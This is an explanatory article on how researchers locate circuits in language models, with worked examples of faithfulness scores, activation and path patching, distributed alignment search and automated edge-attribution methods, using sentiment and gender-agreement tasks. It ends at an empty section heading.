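# Circuits for sentiment and gender agreement in language models, and how they are located

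## Circuits, and how the two tasks are put to a language model

A circuit in a language model is a small part of the model that is causally responsible for one behaviour. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internal values. Researchers have described circuits for picking the right name in a sentence about two people, for comparing years and for several grammatical choices. Two behaviours they have studied are sentiment, where the model must tell a favourable text from an unfavourable one, and gender agreement, where it must choose a word such as "she" or "he" to fit a noun or name.

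Both tasks suit the method because changing one or two words in the prompt reverses the right answer. The difficulty is identifying which components produce the model's answer and knowing whether the identification is correct.

### The transformer as a graph

The models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a score, called a logit, for every token in their vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

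Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described what happens between a model's input and output in terms that circuit research still uses. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, followed by an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron, a simple feed-forward network). Every head and MLP block takes the current vector as input, computes a result and adds it back to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the components have added so far. A later component can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

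Attention heads move information from one token position to another, while an MLP block works on each position separately. The residual stream is therefore the only channel between components in different layers and positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out formally. A head can read only from its own position and earlier ones. In "The heroine went home because", only the last position, "because", has access to the whole prompt, and the logits there determine the next word. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason to look there for any computation that depends on the full input. Attention heads have to carry information about "heroine" to that position. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with no layers predicts each token from only the one before it, so its prediction would be the same if "heroine"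 were replaced with "hero".

Because the residual stream is a sum, the input to any component splits into contributions, one from each earlier component. Circuit researchers treat each contribution as an edge in a graph of the model, which runs from the input tokens through the attention heads and MLP blocks to the logits.

The graph is large even for a small model. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP block each, or 156 components. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, count 32,491 edges in the model's graph. Each head reads the stream through three inputs (two determine which positions it attends to, and the third determines what it takes from them), and each input has its own edge from every earlier node. That makes 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the logits. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta,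 the total is 386,713.

### What makes a subgraph a circuit

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) defines a circuit as the smallest subgraph that is faithful to the model's behaviour on a task, generally no more than 5% of the model. In five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, the circuits for matching a verb to its subject contained an average of 0.71% of the edges, and the circuits for recalling an object's colour contained an average of 3.00%.

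A circuit should be sufficient, meaning that it can do the task when the rest of the model contributes nothing useful, and necessary, meaning that the model fails without it. Testing either property requires ablation, which removes a part's contribution, and the result can depend on what replaces it. Setting an output to zero is simple, but a component's output is rarely zero in normal use, so performance may fall only because later components receive unfamiliar inputs. Using the output's average over many prompts is less disruptive, but that value can still be unnatural. Hanna and colleagues instead insert the value that the same part takes on a different prompt, which is called activation patching.

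Their test of sufficiency needs two prompts. The clean prompt poses the task, and the corrupted prompt differs in the detail that changes the correct answer. They run the model on the corrupted prompt and store what every component outputs. Then they run it on the clean prompt and assemble each component's input edge by edge: edges inside the circuit deliver their current values, and all other edges deliver the stored ones. Most of the model now behaves as if it had received the corrupted prompt. If the output still fits the clean prompt, the circuit must be carrying the information. The score for this is faithfulness:

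F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

Here m is the full model's performance on the clean prompts, m_0 is its performance when everything is corrupted, and m_C is its performance when only the circuit receives clean values. F is 1 when the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 when it does only as well as the corrupted run.

Suppose, for example, that a model scores "she" 4 points above "he" after "heroine" and 4 points below it after "hero". Then m is 4 and m_0 is −4. A circuit that scores "she" 2.8 points above "he" after "heroine" has a faithfulness of (2.8 − (−4))/(4 − (−4)), or 0.85, which is the threshold Hanna and colleagues use. A circuit that scores the two pronouns equally has a faithfulness of 0.5, so a value of 0.5 can mean that the circuit does not favor either pronoun.

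Faithfulness can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A value above 1 means the circuit performs better than the full model, which Hanna and colleagues take as a sign that the circuit lacks edges that work against the right answer. A value below 0 means the circuit performs worse than the fully corrupted model.

Wu and Barez show that the ratio can fall well outside the range 0 to 1 on single questions. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct multiple-choice questions about marketing and measured the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. On one question the full model scored 0.96, the corrupted run 0.53 and the circuit −0.13, which gives a faithfulness of −1.57 (the scores are rounded). On another, the full model scored −0.04 and the corrupted run −0.16. Because these scores were only 0.12 apart, a circuit score of 0.10 gave a faithfulness of 2.15.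 In the oddest case, the full model scored higher on the corrupted question (0.39) than on the clean one (0.17). The circuit scored 0.09, lower than both, but its faithfulness was 1.32. Wu and Barez propose a variant that penalises deviation in either direction and stays between 0 and 1. The ordinary score usually stays in that range on the simple, purpose-built tasks of most circuit research, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

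Necessity has a mirror-image score, which *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) writes as follows:

N = (m − m_without C) / (m − m_0)

For N, the circuit's edges carry corrupted values and all other edges carry clean ones. N is 1 if corrupting the circuit lowers performance as much as corrupting the whole model. A circuit can do well on one score and badly on the other. If a model has two independent routes from "heroine" to "she", either may be enough to perform the task, and neither is necessary. Conversely, breaking one link in a long chain can make the model fail at the task, even though that link could never perform it alone. Hanna and colleagues raise this second problem with earlier work that located abilities only by removing parts of a model and measuring the drop in performance.

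"Faithfulness" can refer to different quantities. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), it is a divergence between the next-token probabilities of the model and those of the circuit, so 0 is perfect. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, note a more basic ambiguity about what a circuit should contain. Some researchers want the parts that help the model perform a task, while others want every part with a measurable effect, including those that push towards the wrong word. Hanna and colleagues take the second approach, since they rank edges by the size of their estimated effect and ignore its sign.

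### From a judgement to a next word

A language model outputs scores for possible next tokens, so an experimenter has to write each task as a prompt whose next token shows the answer. For sentiment, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They filled the gaps from a pool of 85 adjectives and 8 verbs, always with two positive words or two negative ones. After "incredible" and "enjoyed", the next word should be something like "great", and after "horrible" and "hated", something like "terrible". A positive and a negative prompt of the same length make up a clean and corrupted pair. The two prompts differ in the adjective and the verb, which both carry the sentiment.

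For gender, Hanna and colleagues pair "The heroine went home because" with "The hero went home because". The prompts differ by one noun, and the expected next words are "she" and "he", respectively.

Performance on both tasks is measured by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right word minus its score for the wrong one. After "heroine", that is the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". Anything that raises both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged. The difference also changes gradually, whereas a count of correct answers changes only when a different word gets the higher score. This makes the logit difference better suited to testing parts of the model one by one, since each part may have only a small effect.

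Mueller and colleagues note that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. In the gender pair, for example, a pronoun is a likely continuation after "because" whether the subject is a heroine or a hero. Components that promote pronouns in general therefore do much the same in both runs, and swapping their values changes little. The resulting circuit covers the choice between "she" and "he" but leaves out much of what makes the model produce a pronoun at all. Similarly, the film template isolates the difference between praise and blame, so the circuit leaves out the recognition that the text is a film review.

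The model must also be able to do the task, or there is no mechanism to find. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, GPT-2 small chose the right name in 92% of sentences about two people but correctly answered only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions. A circuit for answering those questions in that model would therefore explain very little.

### Three kinds of gender

"Gender agreement" covers several problems. "Heroine" has lexical gender, meaning that being female is part of the word's definition. Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, stress that this is a property of the word, whether or not it refers to a real person. In "Every son loves his parents", "son" refers to no particular person but still takes the pronoun "his".

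"Nurse" has only stereotypical gender. Many people expect "she", but the word's meaning doesn't determine the pronoun. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026), a set of English test prompts, uses the same frame for factual and stereotypical gender: "The sister is nice, isn't" and "The nurse is nice, isn't". The expected word is "she" in both. After "sister", a high score for "she" over "he" shows that the model has learned what the word means. After "nurse", the same score measures bias, since "he" would be equally good English. Names such as Mary fall between the two kinds. Veloso and Schütze follow common practice and count them as factual gender, but concede that inferring a person's gender from a name can be wrong.

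Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes, and other words change form to agree with the noun's class. Corbett's *Number of Genders* counts a language as having gender only if it has this agreement. Spanish has two classes, so "la mesa" (the table) is feminine and "el despacho" (the desk) is masculine. According to *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions*, the genders of inanimate nouns are mostly unrelated to their meaning.

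Linguists disagree about whether English has a grammatical gender system. Veloso and Schütze say that it does not, whereas Corbett counts it as a rare case in which pronouns provide the only evidence of one. For circuit research, this classification matters less than the practical difference between the English and Spanish tasks.

To choose between "she" and "he" after "The heroine went home because", a model needs the meaning of a noun already in the prompt, and attention heads can carry that information to the last position. To choose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", it needs the grammatical gender of a noun that comes after the article. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) built 411 Spanish prompts to test this choice, 223 requiring "el" and 188 requiring "la". One is "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" (the marine animal with eight tentacles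 is), where the answer is "el pulpo" (the octopus). The model has to arrive at "pulpo" before writing it and use its gender to choose the article, although in this sentence it might also take a shortcut, because "animal" is masculine too.

Spanish spelling also gives clues to a noun's gender, which the English pronoun task lacks. *Individual differences matter in heritage language bilingual processing* reports that 99.8% of Spanish nouns ending in -o are masculine, that 96.3% of those ending in -a are feminine, and that about two thirds of nouns have one of these endings. Some of the rest have other reliable endings, but for many, a learner has to learn the gender noun by noun. A wrong article can therefore mean that the model has not identified the noun, has not learned its gender, or has not settled on it in time. A circuit for the Spanish task would have to include recalling the noun,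 so a difference from the English pronoun circuit would not by itself show that the model handles gender separately in the two languages.

### Two claims behind "the gender circuit"

Anyone who speaks of "the sentiment circuit" or "the gender circuit" is making two claims that a good faithfulness score does not establish.

Faithfulness, as defined above, does not show that a circuit is specific to its task, because it concerns only the task for which researchers found the circuit. A subgraph that recovers 85% of the choice between "she" and "he" might consist largely of parts that the model uses for many other predictions. Researchers can test for specificity by comparing circuits across tasks, either by measuring their overlap (how many parts they share) or by running one circuit on another's prompts. This matters for gender because some researchers try to reduce bias by ablating the parts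 that produce stereotyped answers. If the same parts also connect "sister" with "she", ablating them damages the model's ordinary knowledge of English.

The other claim is that the circuit is reliable, meaning that a different sample of prompts, search method or model would lead to much the same parts. Each search depends on choices that researchers could have made differently, including the cut-off. Hanna and colleagues require a circuit to recover 85% of the model's performance, while Veloso and Schütze accept 80%. A lower cut-off can let a smaller set of edges qualify as the circuit.

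## Locating components by swapping activations

The faithfulness test needs a proposed circuit. To find candidates, researchers apply the same operation, activation patching, to one component at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this search exploratory and the later test of a whole circuit confirmatory.

### Activation patching step by step

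Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs of the model. For the choice between "she" and "he", they would go as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "The heroine went home because", and store the output of every component at every position.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, "The hero went home because", and record the logit difference between "she" and "he".
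3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's output at one position with the stored clean value. Let everything after that point recompute, and record the new logit difference.

The experimenter repeats step 3 for the next component and position. In GPT-2 small, which has 156 components, a ten-token prompt requires 1,560 patched runs, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. They can also start with a coarser sweep that patches the whole residual stream at each layer and position, which shows roughly where the information leaves the noun and reaches the last word.

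Researchers usually report the result on the same scale as faithfulness, with the patched run in place of the circuit:

restored share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is +3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted prompt, and +0.6 after patching one attention head. The restored share is (0.6 + 3)/(3 + 3), or 60%.

As with faithfulness, a score of 50% can mean merely that the model no longer prefers either word. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend looking at the two logits separately, to see whether the logit for "she" has risen or the logit for "he" has only fallen. They still prefer the logit difference to probabilities, because a component that adds 2 to a word's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

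Patching is closely related to causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating a cause's direct effect from its effects through intermediate variables. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats the components of a language model as intermediate variables, like the aspirin in this example.

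Their example prompt was "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To get the indirect effect through a component, they used activation patching, which here meant keeping "nurse" in the prompt but giving the component the value it has after "man". For the direct effect they did the reverse, changing the prompt to "man" while holding the component at its "nurse" value. An experimenter can run a model on the same sentence with and without a change, whereas nobody in a drug trial can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

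### Restoring an answer and breaking it

The procedure above, called denoising, copies clean values into a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient for the right answer. Researchers can also copy corrupted values into a clean run, called noising, to test whether the component is necessary.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two can give very different results. Suppose that head C promotes "she" at the last position and takes its information from two earlier heads, A and B. C may need both of them (an AND arrangement), or either one may be enough (an OR arrangement).

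| Arrangement | Clean value of A in a corrupted run | Corrupted value of A in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs A and B | No effect, since B is still corrupted | The answer is lost |
| C needs A or B | The answer returns | No effect, since B is still clean |

Denoising alone would miss A and B in the AND arrangement, and noising alone would miss them in the OR arrangement. Either method would find C.

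Trained models contain both arrangements. An AND arises when a later head uses an earlier head's output. An OR arises with backup heads, which do little until another head fails. When researchers ablated a head that copies the right name into GPT-2 small's answer, a backup head took over much of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such compensation offset about 70% of the loss, so the ablated head would seem to have only about 30% of its real effect.

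Denoising also tends to favour late components. A late head's stored output was computed from clean values in all the earlier layers, so copying it can restore the answer while the earlier heads remain corrupted. This shows that the information passes through the head, but the head may not have helped compute it.

### Path patching

Patching a head can affect every later component, so a large effect doesn't show which connection matters. Suppose head A influences the output and head B reads from A. B might relay A's information to the logits, or A might affect the logits directly while B only strengthens or weakens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the two cases look identical under ordinary patching. Path patching distinguishes them by letting the change reach only a chosen receiver.

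*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) applies a version of the procedure to GPT-2 small. The task uses sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and end with words like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right next word is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. The method runs the model on the original prompt, but sets the sending head to its value from the other prompt and freezes all other attention heads at their original values, so they can't pass the change on. It saves the value that the receiver computes under these conditions, then runs the original prompt a final time with that value in the receiver. The change in logit difference measures the importance of the path from sender to receiver. Because this version lets MLP blocks recompute, a path that counts as direct may still run through them.

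Researchers trace a full circuit backwards, as *The Same But Different* (2024) describes. They look first for the heads that act directly on the logits, then for the heads that feed into those, and so on towards the input. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) generalises the technique into a formalism for claims about where in a model a behaviour is located.

When Zhang and Nanda searched for the name circuit by patching one head at a time and measuring the logit difference, they found only one of the three main heads that copy the right name. They concluded that a full account of the circuit needed both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

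### Why patching has largely replaced ablation

Ablation can also locate components and needs no second prompt, but it removes everything a component contributes. In "The Colosseum is in", a component may matter because it encodes that the text is English, that the sentence is about a location, or that the landmark is the Colosseum. If zeroing the component disrupts the answer "Rome", the loss of any of these could be the reason. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching lets the experimenter choose which information to change. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while using "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language.

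Mean ablation keeps what the component contributes on every prompt and removes only what varies. But if a head writes one vector after "hero" and another after "heroine", their average may not correspond to any noun. For this reason, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) uses values from another prompt, citing the argument that zeros and averages both push a model too far from states it could actually reach.

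Zhang and Nanda found signs of this problem with another kind of corruption, adding random noise to the vectors of the key words. They compared it with swapping the words for similar ones. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, patching a group of MLP layers produced a peak effect two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps. In GPT-2 small, noise made a first-layer head seem to harm performance on the name task, although earlier evidence indicated that the head helps. The head normally attends from the second mention of a name to the first, and this pattern largely disappeared under noise. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, but recommend word swaps.

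### Patching along a single direction

Even a well-chosen patch replaces a whole vector, and the vector may carry many kinds of information. If a property such as gender corresponds to one direction in the space of activations, an experimenter can swap that property alone. Let **v** be a vector of length 1 that points in this direction. The product **v**·**h** is then a single number that measures how far the activation **h** extends along **v**. The patched activation is

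**h**_patched = **h**_base + (**v**·**h**_source − **v**·**h**_base) **v**

where **h**_base comes from the run under study and **h**_source from the other prompt. The result has the source's value along **v** and is otherwise unchanged.

There are several simple ways to find **v**, and Tigges and colleagues used four of them to look for a direction for sentiment:

- **Difference of means:** subtract the average activation for negative words from the average for positive words.
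- **Logistic regression:** train a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and use its weights as the direction.
- **K-means:** sort the activations into two clusters without using the labels, and take the line between the cluster centres.
- **Principal component analysis (PCA):** take the direction along which the activations vary most, again without labels.

All four methods use only the activations, so they may find a direction that correlates with the property but doesn't affect the output. Patching tests whether it does. In the open model Pythia-1.4b, patching along the difference of means reversed 82% of the answers to simple film-review prompts, while patching along a random direction reversed none.

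### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) chooses the direction by its effect on the output, and the direction it found reversed every answer in the same test. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method using a very small network.

The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs after a rotation of 20 degrees, so each unit mixes both inputs. The network adds the values of the two units, subtracts 1.8 and answers "true" if the result is positive. For the inputs 0 and 1, the units hold −0.34 and 0.94, and the result is −1.2, so the network answers "false".

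Suppose an experimenter tries to change only the first input to 1 by copying the first unit's value, 0.60, from a run on the inputs 1 and 1. The answer should become "true", but the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer is still "false". The swap fails because the first unit doesn't represent the first input. If the experimenter undoes the rotation before swapping and reapplies it afterwards, the first coordinate is the first input, so the output is 0.08 and the answer is "true".

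In a language model nobody knows the rotation beforehand, so DAS learns it. The patched activation is

**ĥ** = R⁻¹[(I − D) R **h**_base + D R **h**_source]

R rotates the activation, D is a matrix of zeros and ones that selects some of the rotated coordinates, and I is the identity matrix. The selected coordinates come from the source and the rest from the base, and R⁻¹ rotates the result back. If D selects a single coordinate, this is the same as the directional patch above, with **v** as the matching row of R.

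Training minimises the loss

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(cᵢ | xᵢ, **ĥ**ᵢ)

over N pairs of prompts. Here xᵢ is the base prompt and cᵢ is the answer that would be right if only the chosen property had the source's value. For "The hero went home because" with "heroine" as the source, that answer is "she". Gradient descent adjusts R and leaves the model's own weights alone. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the patched model gives the intended answer. In the original method, the experimenter decides how many coordinates to swap. Boundless DAS, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced, learns this number too.

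Even when DAS scores perfectly, what it has found can be unclear. Geiger and colleagues scored 100% with DAS on a model that judges whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". The apparent representation of entailment turned out to consist of separate representations of the two words.

### The dispute over learned directions

DAS searches for any direction that changes the output, so it might find one that works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Suppose the activation differs between the two prompts along a "disconnected" direction, which has no effect on later computation, but is the same along a "dormant" direction, which could change the output. Patching along the sum of the two directions uses the difference in the disconnected direction to move the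 activation along the dormant one.

Their illustration is a network whose three hidden units hold x, 0 and x for an input x. The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus the third, which comes to x. Suppose the input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching along the sum of the first two units changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though the third unit, which normally determines the output, still holds 1.

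They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the task with two names. They trained DAS to find a direction for the order of the names, once in the residual stream after layer 8 and once among the neurons of that layer's MLP block. Earlier work had found that this block contributes little to the task. A matrix reduces the block's 3,072 neuron values to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the neuron space are disconnected. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference after each patch. A fall of more than 100% means the model on average prefers the other name.

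| What Makelov and colleagues patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, they counted a direction as disconnected if the main name-copying heads do not read it. In the MLP block, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and patching the whole block slightly strengthened the original answer. They even found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

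Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same test to the third unit of the small network, which does carry the signal. Removing the disconnected part of that direction leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so the output is 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore also reject the correct explanation. They argue that useful representations will generally overlap with directions that later weights ignore.

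Wu and colleagues also doubted the experimental evidence. The learned MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of these sentences right, and they regarded the low rate as a failure to find any structure. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues objected that a learned direction needs many training examples and a test on new ones.

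The objection about the small network is sound, and Makelov and colleagues had conceded that its labels are arbitrary, because a suitable rotation of the hidden layer turns the misleading direction into the genuine one. Their case for real models is stronger. A signal often comes from several components, so a component that shifts the logit difference by almost half can matter even if it rarely reverses an answer alone. The result with random weights is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the MLP block had learned something about name order.

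Both groups' results support patching the residual stream. In Wu and colleagues' own tests, DAS reached about 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. Makelov and colleagues recommend the residual stream because every update to a token position goes through it, so no earlier component at that position can bypass the patch.

The problem extends beyond DAS. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that patching along a difference of means also produces activations outside the model's natural range. To see why, suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point √2 × r from the centre, which is outside the circle. The objection to zero ablation therefore still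 applies to patching from a real prompt, though less strongly.

Grant and colleagues consider such a departure harmless for claims about the output if it has no effect on the later layers, but harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, because the output may then confirm a hypothesis for the wrong reason. They added a penalty for unnatural activations to DAS training in a 7-billion-parameter model, which reduced the departures without lowering accuracy.

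### Controls in current work

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) follow much of this advice in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They use DAS to study several features of grammar, including pronoun gender. They learn one direction at a time in the residual stream and test each one on 100 new pairs of prompts.

Random labels also serve as a control. For number agreement, the model normally chooses between "is" and "are" after a beginning such as "The man beside the car" or "The men beside the car". The control keeps the same beginnings but measures the choice between two unrelated words, "dog" and "run". If a direction learned for "is" and "are" also shifts this choice, it isn't specific to agreement. A similar control applies each direction to a different grammatical construction, where it should also have no effect.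 The learned directions had clearly larger effects on the same construction in other languages than on either control.

These controls can detect a direction that changes outputs indiscriminately, but they may miss a dormant pathway, since its effects could be as specific as those of the normal one. Choosing the residual stream gives more protection against being misled by a dormant pathway.

Boguraev and colleagues also check whether the effect persists, as it should, when they measure the same grammatical property with new answer words. They could not run this check for pronoun gender because they found no alternative answers that worked across their languages. A direction that switches "he" to "she" in their tests might therefore control those two pronouns without representing gender more generally.

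## Automated search over connections, neurons and features

Activation patching and path patching test one component or connection at a time, which is too slow for a whole model. Testing GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections (edges) exactly takes one run per edge for each pair of prompts, so 100 pairs require more than three million runs. Larger models need even more, because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

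### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which automates the patching that researchers had done by hand. It starts with the complete graph and prunes it:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store the output of every component.
2. Begin at the logits and work back towards the input, one component at a time.
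3. For each edge into the current component, replace the value it delivers with the stored corrupted value, and measure how much the model's predictions change.
4. If the change is below a threshold τ, leave the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore it.

The edges that survive form the circuit. Written out, the rule in step 4 is to remove an edge if

D(G‖H_new) − D(G‖H) < τ

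Here G is the full model, H is the current subgraph and H_new is H without the edge. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another and equals 0 when they are identical. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

One test of ACDC used the "Greater-Than" task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The same paper also reports a test of ACDC on English pronouns.

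ACDC tests each edge with all earlier removals still in place, so it can detect some dependencies that separate tests miss. For example, if either of two edges is enough to carry the gender of "heroine" to the last position, ACDC removes the first edge it tests and keeps the second, which is now needed. The resulting circuit works but contains only one of the two routes, and which one depends on the order of the tests. The order changed the result in one of the paper's experiments.

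ACDC is also sensitive to other settings. It performed poorly with corrupted values on two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros. It still needs a forward pass for every edge, which *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes as very time-consuming.

### EAP: estimating every edge at once

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed estimating the effect of a patch from a gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as an internal value changes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so Nanda estimates that attribution patching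 is about 30,000 times faster.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the output **z**′_u of every component u.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and store the output **z**_u.
3. Make a backward pass from the clean run, which gives the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input of every component v. The loss can simply be the logit difference with its sign reversed.
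4. Score the edge from u to v by multiplying the change in u's output by the gradient at v's input:

score(u→v) = (**z**′_u − **z**_u) · ∇_v L

5. Average the scores over many prompt pairs and rank the edges by absolute value.

A positive score means that corrupting the edge should raise the loss, so the edge helps the model give the right answer. One backward pass is enough for all edges because a component's input is the sum of the contributions from its incoming edges, so the gradient with respect to that input is also the gradient with respect to each contribution.

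Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had traced by hand. EAP recovered the known edges better on two of the tasks and ACDC on the third. This was surprising because ACDC measures the patching effects that EAP only estimates, and the estimates were poor. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and tended to be about twice their size. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better than EAP alone in their test.

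However, matching a hand-traced circuit turned out to be a weak standard. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the known circuit for the task with two names had a faithfulness of 0%.

### EAP-IG: averaging gradients between the prompts

A gradient describes the output only near the point where it is taken, and the output may be flat there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with the function

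f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If the corrupted input is 0 and the clean input is 2, the outputs differ by 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is 0. Multiplying this gradient by the change in the input gives 0 × 2 = 0, as if x had no influence.

Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line between the two inputs. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplied by the change in the input, this gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, the true difference. For an input x and a baseline x′, the general formula is

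IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The scores of all input variables add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′).

Hanna and colleagues combined this with EAP to make EAP-IG. They blend the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, run the model on each blend and average the gradients:

score(u→v) = (**z**′_u − **z**_u) · (1/m) Σ ∂L(**z**′ + (k/m)(**z** − **z**′))/∂**z**_v, summed over k = 1 to m

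Here **z** and **z**′ without a subscript are the token vectors of the two prompts, and **z**_v is the input to v. They use m = 5, so EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP. Five steps give only an approximation. In the example above, the gradients at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives a score of 0.8 instead of 1. The scores also aren't guaranteed to add up exactly for edges deep inside the model, because activations there don't follow a straight line as the input changes.

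Another practical advantage of EAP-IG is that it can use KL divergence as its loss. EAP can't, because the divergence between the unmodified model and itself is at its minimum of 0, where every gradient is 0. EAP-IG computes gradients on the blended prompts, where they are not zero.

Hanna and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching of each edge on six tasks in GPT-2 small:

- **Verb agreement:** EAP's circuits for sentences like "The keys on the cabinet" had no faithfulness until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP had underrated a crucial edge from the token vectors to the first MLP block, which EAP-IG ranked highly.
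- **Gender bias:** For prompts like "The nurse said that", paired with "The man said that", both methods reached a faithfulness above 0.8. Exact patching did better only for circuits of up to 500 edges.
- **Two names:** With the logit difference as the measure, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

EAP-IG's advantage over EAP comes from doing better among the 50 or so most important edges, which matter most for a small circuit. Its errors were nearly as large as EAP's, and over the full list of edges its ranking agreed less well with exact patching than EAP's did. A simpler method that averages only the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts matched EAP-IG on five of the six tasks.

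### Correcting the gradients

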